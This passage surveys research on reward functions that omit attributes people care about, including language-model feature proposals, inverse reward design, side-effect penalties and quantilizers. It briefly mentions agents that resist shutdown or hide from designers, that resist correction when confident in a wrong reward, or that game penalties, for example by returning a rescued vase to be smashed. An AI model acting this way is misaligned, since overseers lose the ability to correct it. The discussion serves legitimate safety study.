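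Merker and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on a real arm that had to carry a knife through a kitchen while keeping clear of a cat and a stove. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard method still brought the knife much closer to it after ten questions than the edited beliefs did, which led to paths that kept clear. The stove had a different problem, because the robot measured its distance from the centre of the cooktop and so counted the arm as far away even when it passed close to the edge. More questions would improve the weight on this feature but not change how it measures distance.

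### When the attribute is not on the list

Both of the 2026 methods choose from a list of candidate features, so they can resolve uncertainty about a feature's weight but can't discover an attribute missing from the list. If the robot never calculates the cup's distance from a person's body, the first method can't detect that this distance varies, and the second has no basis for asking about it. When two paths differ only in that distance, a person's choice between them would provide no information by the robot's calculation, so the robot favors any other question.

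Telling her what to focus on may make the omission even harder to notice. If she compares two paths freely, her concern for her own safety can lead to answers that the listed features explain badly. If she follows an instruction to consider only the laptop, she will set that concern aside, and her answers will look consistent.

Feature traces can add a new feature because the robot builds it from joint and object positions. But the person has to recognize what is missing and spend several minutes teaching it. Combining the approaches could spare her this effort by letting something else suggest what belongs on the list.

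### Features proposed by language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people care about, so they can suggest features that a robot's designers forgot. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) describes ALGAE, a method that alternates between two steps. First, ALGAE gives a language model a description of the task and two contrasting paths, with the full state at every moment, and prompts it for features missing from the current reward. For a robot that waters plants, one such feature might be the right height above the plant. Second, ALGAE fits the weights with the new features included and compares the resulting predictions with the person's demonstrations. If they still don't match, ALGAE can prompt the language model for more features.

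The second step helps the method reject bad suggestions, because a feature that explains nothing about the demonstrations won't improve the predictions. However, like every other method that relies on demonstrations, this check can't distinguish between features that always change together. If the cup's height and its distance from a person did so, a language model could suggest either feature and the predictions would match the demonstrations equally well, even if common sense favoured the right one.

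In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the user instead tells the robot what it got wrong. Her words determine the features, and her demonstrations then determine the weights. The reasoning is that language conveys what matters well, while demonstrations better convey how much it matters. "Keep it away from my face" names an attribute that dozens of pushes might leave ambiguous, but few people could state its weight. The user can also express wishes that no language model would guess, such as keeping the cup away from one particular photograph. But the robot can learn only about problems that the user has noticed.

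Naming the right features is not enough to produce a good reward. In a simulated walking task in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model had to write a reward using four measurements of the walker's body and two constants, a standing height and a walking speed. It was not told which of them the task depended on. It correctly picked forward velocity, uprightness and torso height, but combined them in a way that penalized walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, neither of which was a mistake in this task. The resulting reward favoured not walking at all, and the learning algorithm had to undo part of it before it could make progress.

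In this case the language model identified all three needed quantities, but one success doesn't show how often it would do so. The task was also easier than finding an omitted attribute, because the measurements were already in the prompt. Demonstrations or comparisons could correct the model's error in combining the quantities, since it had included the right features. If it had left out forward velocity, no adjustment to the other two weights could have rewarded the robot for walking.

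A language model can also remove an attribute, as the filters in the two papers by Merker and colleagues show. The prompts tell it to keep a feature only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and to drop it if this is unclear. This is a sensible way to avoid asking people about forks and apples, but it makes the model more likely to drop features that matter because of rare dangers or personal attachments. Suppose the bowl on the table is an heirloom and its owner minds the cup passing close to it. A typical person would not mind, so the language model would probably call this irrelevant.

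What happens next depends on the method. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot excludes the bowl from its search for neglected features, so it never asks about it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot starts with an estimate near zero for the bowl's reward weight. It asks the language model about each feature ten times, and its confidence in this estimate rises with the number of "irrelevant" answers. If all ten answers are "irrelevant", the robot is about as confident in the estimate as it is in a typical weight that the person demonstrated well. The person's answers could still change the estimate, but the robot has little reason to ask questions that involve the bowl. The second design is safer because the robot can still learn the attribute, though with difficulty.

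The prompts also hint at the hazards the language model is supposed to identify. The kitchen prompt describes the knife as having a sharp, pointed tip and mentions a live cat nearby, and the coffee prompt includes a warning that the cup might slip. Whoever wrote these descriptions had already thought of the main hazards. A stricter test would give a language model only what the robot's sensors record, remove one attribute that people care about, and count how often the model proposes that attribute. The results should be reported separately for concerns that most people share and for those of a single user, since a language model's knowledge of typical people helps only with the first kind.

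Even when a language model correctly suggests the missing attribute, the robot may have no way to measure it. The model can easily turn "distance from the person" into a formula if the robot tracks where she is. It can also propose "her comfort", but the robot would then have to calculate that from joint and object positions, and any simple measure, such as the speed of the cup near her head, would cover only part of what makes her uncomfortable.

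## Limiting the damage from attributes nobody has named

Until someone notices a missing attribute, people can't teach it to a robot and can only limit the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to do this in their shared-budget model. The robot can leave the omitted attributes as they are, or the person can keep revising the objective. For both, they assume that each extra unit of an attribute adds no more value than the one before and uses at least as much of the budget.

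### Holding the omitted attributes still

Suppose the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the designer writes a proxy that equals true utility when the omitted attributes have those values. By Proposition 2, the proxy then equals true utility in every state the robot can reach, so raising the proxy raises true utility by the same amount.

In the content-recommendation example, a system that starts with revenue, quality, diversity and well-being at (1, 1, 5, 5) has about half of its budget left. If it freezes diversity and well-being, it can still raise revenue and quality to 5, which increases utility from 12 to the maximum of 20. But a system that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) has no budget left, so if it freezes diversity and well-being, it can't improve, and utility stays at 16. Freezing prevents the harm, but it also rules out every useful trade between included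 and omitted attributes.

The designer still has to value the included attributes correctly. For instance, if engagement is worth more in a healthy community, the proxy has to value it according to today's level of well-being. Getting a robot to keep an attribute constant when nobody has described it to the robot is a harder problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult when the omitted attributes are many and unknown.

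### Revising the objective as the robot works

In the second approach, the person looks at the state of the world at regular intervals. Each time, she can keep the objective, replace it or switch the robot off.

If she knows only that the robot will raise its proxy, she gets the best guarantee by switching it off immediately (Proposition 3). The proof uses a robot that raises an included attribute at a tiny rate, ε, and lowers an omitted one at the rate 1 ÷ ε. In the earlier example, utility is (1 − exp(−x)) + (1 − exp(−y)), the total of x and y may not exceed zero, and the proxy is x. If the world starts at (−1, 1) and ε is 0.01, then after a tenth of a unit of time x has risen to −0.999, y has dropped to −9, and utility has fallen from −1.09 to about −8,100. However often she checks, a robot with a small enough ε can do this much damage before her first check, provided y can fall far enough.

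This robot destroys resources for almost no gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient. An efficient robot never moves to a state if another feasible state would have at least as high a proxy value, keep every attribute at least as close to its starting value, and keep at least one attribute closer. It may still lower diversity, but only when that is needed to increase revenue or engagement.

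Theorem 3 says that the person can then get a guaranteed improvement, at least for small changes. She includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, or utility per unit of resource. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every included attribute has a higher sensitivity than every omitted one. Since sensitivities change gradually, this remains true close to the starting state.
2. An efficient robot never raises an omitted attribute, and it spends whatever it frees on the included ones.
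3. Each unit of resource therefore moves from a place where it does less good to a place where it does more.
4. Sensitivities shift as the robot moves, but the resulting error grows with the square of the distance, while the gain grows in proportion to the distance. For small enough moves, the gain is larger.

At (−1, 1), the sensitivity of x is exp(1), or 2.72, and the sensitivity of y is exp(−1), or 0.37. She should therefore include x:

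| x, y | Sensitivity of x | Sensitivity of y | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 | 2.72 | 0.37 | −1.09 |
| −0.5, 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.61 | −0.26 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 0.61 | 1.65 | −0.26 |

Raising x helps until the world reaches (0, 0), where both sensitivities equal 1. At that point she has to stop the robot or change its objective, because raising x further does more harm than good.

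Proposition 4 therefore limits how far the robot can travel between two checks, so that it stays within the region where Theorem 3 guarantees an improvement. If x rises by 0.4 between checks, the robot overshoots slightly and reaches (0.2, −0.2), where utility is −0.04. She can then tell it to maximize y instead. If x rises by 3 before her first check, the robot has already reached (2, −2), where utility is −5.5, much worse than at the start.

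With more attributes, the process can stop before it reaches the best state. Suppose three attributes have sensitivities of 1, 1 and 0.2, and the objective can include only one. Moving resources from the third attribute to the first would help, but an efficient robot may take them from the second instead.

Proposition 5 avoids this by combining the two approaches. At each check, the person includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot freezes all the others. The recommendation system reaches the best state in two rounds:

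| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Utility | Next objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 16 | Revenue and well-being |
| 5, 1, 7, 5 | 18 | Quality and diversity |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | None |

In general, utility can't fall in any round, and the process can settle only where the budget is used up and all sensitivities are equal. Because returns never increase and costs never fall, no feasible state is better than the one where it settles.

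In the first round, however, the designers have to put community well-being into the objective, even though they originally left it out because they couldn't measure it. The model limits how many attributes an objective can contain at once, but it lets the person choose any of them and assumes she knows how sensitive each one is. These guarantees therefore suit someone who has too many concerns to write down at once better than someone who is unaware of one of them.

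Noticing that things are getting worse may still protect her, even if she doesn't know why. In the two-attribute example, utility falls by 0.01 as x goes from 0 to 0.1 and by 1.09 as x goes from 0 to 1, so she gets a warning while the loss is still small. But this works only if the harm shows quickly, which it doesn't when a community declines over several years. She also has to be able to intervene, and a system that is confident in a wrong reward may resist.

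*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses overall judgements of this kind to repair a reward. Its method collects preferences between pairs of runs, one from an agent that follows the current reward and one from a reference policy. Someone can prefer one run to another without being able to name the attribute that makes the difference. But the method did relatively poorly without two extra terms that regularize the repair, and removing even one of them made the results worse in simulations of pandemic policy and glucose monitoring.

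### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and it doesn't need repeated checks. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target across terrain with dirt and grass. She wants it to arrive quickly and stay off the grass. She doesn't expect lava, so her reward doesn't penalize it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it.

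The robot assumes that Alice tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the settings she tested. For any candidate set of true weights, w, it calculates

probability of w is proportional to prior probability of w × exp(β × R(w)) ÷ Z(w)

R(w) is how good the behaviour produced by the written reward would be in the tested settings if w were correct. β measures how reliably Alice designs rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she might have written, so a candidate is not favoured just because it rates all behaviour highly.

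If the tested settings contain no lava, the weight on lava affects neither R(w) nor Z(w). The robot's probabilities for that weight therefore keep their initial values, no matter how carefully Alice tested everything else.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the weight on each square of lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, and a shortcut across one square saves 2 units of reward. The average weight is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut for an expected gain of 2. A risk-averse robot looks at the worst case, a loss of 8, and takes the detour.

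Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a planner of this second kind. It draws a sample of plausible weights and picks the path with the best worst-case reward. In early tests, it worked much better when it took the worst case separately at every step. One sampled set of weights then has to give a low reward to only one kind of terrain, instead of to all of them at once.

The planner also needs a reference point, since rewards have no natural zero. If lava were the reference, the robot would treat it as the safe default and leave it only for something that was better under every sampled set of weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references, and the average features from the tested settings worked best. They suspect this was because the new maps resembled the old ones.

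They ran the experiments on grids. The maps Alice tested were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The new maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The main measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered lava:

| What the robot could observe | Result |
|---|---|
| One indicator for each terrain, including lava | Inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot |
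| Two sensors that agreed on the tested maps but disagreed about lava | It was less often fooled by lava that looked like a target |
| 50 raw readings, with no indicator for lava | About the same benefit as with indicators |
| Outputs of a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and target | Much harder for all methods |

In the last two tests, Alice's reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. With raw readings, she fitted it to 1,000 samples of these three terrains. Nobody had told the robot that lava existed, but lava produced different readings from the other terrains. Many reward functions gave the same results on dirt, grass and the target but different results on lava, so the robot was uncertain about lava and avoided it.

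The case with the classifier was harder because the classifier assigned every square to one of the three familiar terrains. If it labelled lava as a target, it discarded much of the information that could have warned the robot.

The method can therefore help with an omitted attribute only if that attribute affects some feature. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their method can't do well unless the prior gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. In their example, a robot sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, and a weighted sum of those amounts probably can't express what Alice wants. The method wouldn't help the robot arm from the kitchen example, because a person's presence affects none of its three features. If the arm also had raw camera readings, and its designer had tested it in an empty kitchen, a person at the table would be unfamiliar,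 and the arm might avoid her even without any idea of personal space.

But a risk-averse robot might also avoid a vase of flowers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. They expect robots will have to ask their designers about unfamiliar things. Their method is also slow, because the robot has to solve planning problems to work out what the designer meant.

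*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) raises a second objection, which is that inverse reward design assumes the written reward was right for the settings the designer tested. Suppose she tested the arm with people at the table and didn't notice how close the cup came to them. The arm would treat her reward as evidence that she didn't mind the cup being that close.

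### Penalizing side effects

Krakovna and colleagues discourage disruption in general, without asking what the designer meant. Their approach subtracts an impact penalty from the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − λ × deviation from a baseline

λ sets the strength of the penalty. The baseline is a state to compare with, such as what the world would look like if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues measure the deviation by relative reachability, which is how much harder it has become for the agent to reach other states:

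deviation = average over all states of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0)

In its simplest form, reachability is 1 for a state the agent can get to and 0 for one it can't. Suppose a room has 100 possible states and a vase is intact in 50 of them. Breaking the vase puts those 50 permanently out of reach, so the deviation is 0.5. Pushing a chair aside gives a deviation of zero, since the agent can push it back. If λ is 10, the penalty for breaking the vase is 5 units of reward, so the agent walks around it unless the detour would lose more reward than that. An agent that earns 50 units for making an omelette can still break the eggs, because the reward outweighs the penalty.

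The baseline turned out to matter a great deal. Krakovna and colleagues tested three:

- The starting state. An agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it, because eating it would have changed the world irreversibly.
- The state that would exist if the agent had never acted. An agent that earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, as would have happened without it.
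- The state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This is the stepwise inaction baseline, and it avoids both problems.

The scores below are for a version of relative reachability that also counts how long it takes to reach a state. A score of 1 is the best possible, and 0 is the score for the undesired behaviour:

| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Never acted | Stepwise inaction |
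|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Rescue the vase | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |
| Don't push a box into a corner | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

In two of the three tests, a penalty with the wrong baseline led to worse behaviour than no penalty. The good results also depended on choosing λ well. For each test, Krakovna and colleagues picked the value that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see, but a designer can't score λ this way on an attribute that nobody has named.

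Even the best baseline can fail. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing for a moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it. The exact measure is also impractical outside small grids because it compares every pair of states.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might later have. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes any action that changes how well the agent could pursue these goals:

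penalty = λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|) ÷ (sum of Qᵢ(nothing))

Qᵢ is the most reward of type i that the agent could collect afterwards. Suppose the agent could collect 10 units of each of two auxiliary rewards if it did nothing, but pushing a crate into a corner would reduce the second to 4. The change is 6 out of 20, so at λ = 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 6/20, or about 0.2.

The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble what people want. Broken factory equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the right one. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects. They take this as a sign that the ability to pursue one goal is correlated with the ability to pursue others.

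Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids shutdown can pursue its goals better than one that is off, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it from hiding from its designers. The basic version still failed a test with an off switch, because it looked only one step ahead and the shutdown it prevented would have come later. They propose simulating more steps.

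In their experiments, the penalty could make the agent useless. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the run. The agent could then collect no auxiliary reward, so the penalty for finishing was exactly λ, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished. If λ was too small, the agent caused side effects again. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. This is sensible as long as the agent becomes useful before it becomes harmful, which seemed to be the case on their grids.

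*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that this method protects only the agent's own future options. This is a serious weakness for many omitted attributes. When the robot arm passes a cup under someone's chin, it can bring the cup back a second later. It has lost no abilities, so the penalty is no larger than for any other movement, even though the person was frightened. The recommendation system could likewise restore diversity at any time, so a penalty on lost options might let it keep diversity at zero for years. Both penalties also depend on how the agent represents the world. If its states don't record whether a bystander is hurt, injuring her doesn't make any recorded state unreachable.

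The paper's alternative first constrains harm to the person, then lets the agent pursue its own objective within that constraint. This addresses the question of whose options count, but someone still has to define harm.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that such penalties looked promising for some types of side effect but that important problems remained. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but penalizes only negative effects. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ automatically, raising it after an observed failure and lowering it after safe actions. This adjustment helps only with harms that someone can observe.

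### Choosing a good action instead of the best one

A quantilizer limits how hard a system optimizes. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2016, and Cross and colleagues describe it as a system that picks from the top share q of actions instead of taking the single best one. The designer must supply a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action before any optimization. It could, for example, describe what human workers normally do. The quantilizer ranks actions by its proxy, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a share q of the base distribution, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its base probability.

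This gives a limit that holds for every attribute, named or not:

probability of a harmful action ≤ (1 ÷ q) × its probability under the base distribution

With q at 1 per cent, the quantilizer takes actions in the top share 100 times as often as workers do, and never takes any others. If workers take some disastrous action once in a million decisions, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000. A maximizer would take it every time if it scored highest on the proxy.

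How much the limit helps depends on the base distribution. The railway agent from Cross and colleagues rates the collision above the other three switch settings. If the base distribution makes all four equally likely and q is 50 per cent, the quantilizer picks either the collision or the best setting, and the trains crash half the time. If the base distribution instead describes human signallers who cause a collision once in 100,000 decisions, setting q to 10 per cent keeps the risk to one in 10,000.

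Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers as one possible approach because their theorems concern what happens as optimization power grows without limit. They think quantilizers might also be easier to redirect once people notice a mistake, but they don't test this. Krakovna and colleagues note that quantilizers help prevent side effects but provide no way to measure them.

Developers of language models already use related limits, such as penalizing a model for moving too far from its pretrained version and stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment, and warn that they also reduce the value it can produce. A quantilizer has a similar drawback, because it can do no better than the best actions that already have some probability in the base distribution. A higher q makes it safer but brings it closer to ordinary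 behaviour.

Small risks also add up. If each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent decisions is about 63 per cent. The designer could lower this by raising q, but only to the workers' own rate, about 1 per cent over the same number of decisions. For a task that people have never done, the designer has no record of ordinary behaviour to build the base distribution from. If she makes one up, she has to judge for herself which actions should be rare.
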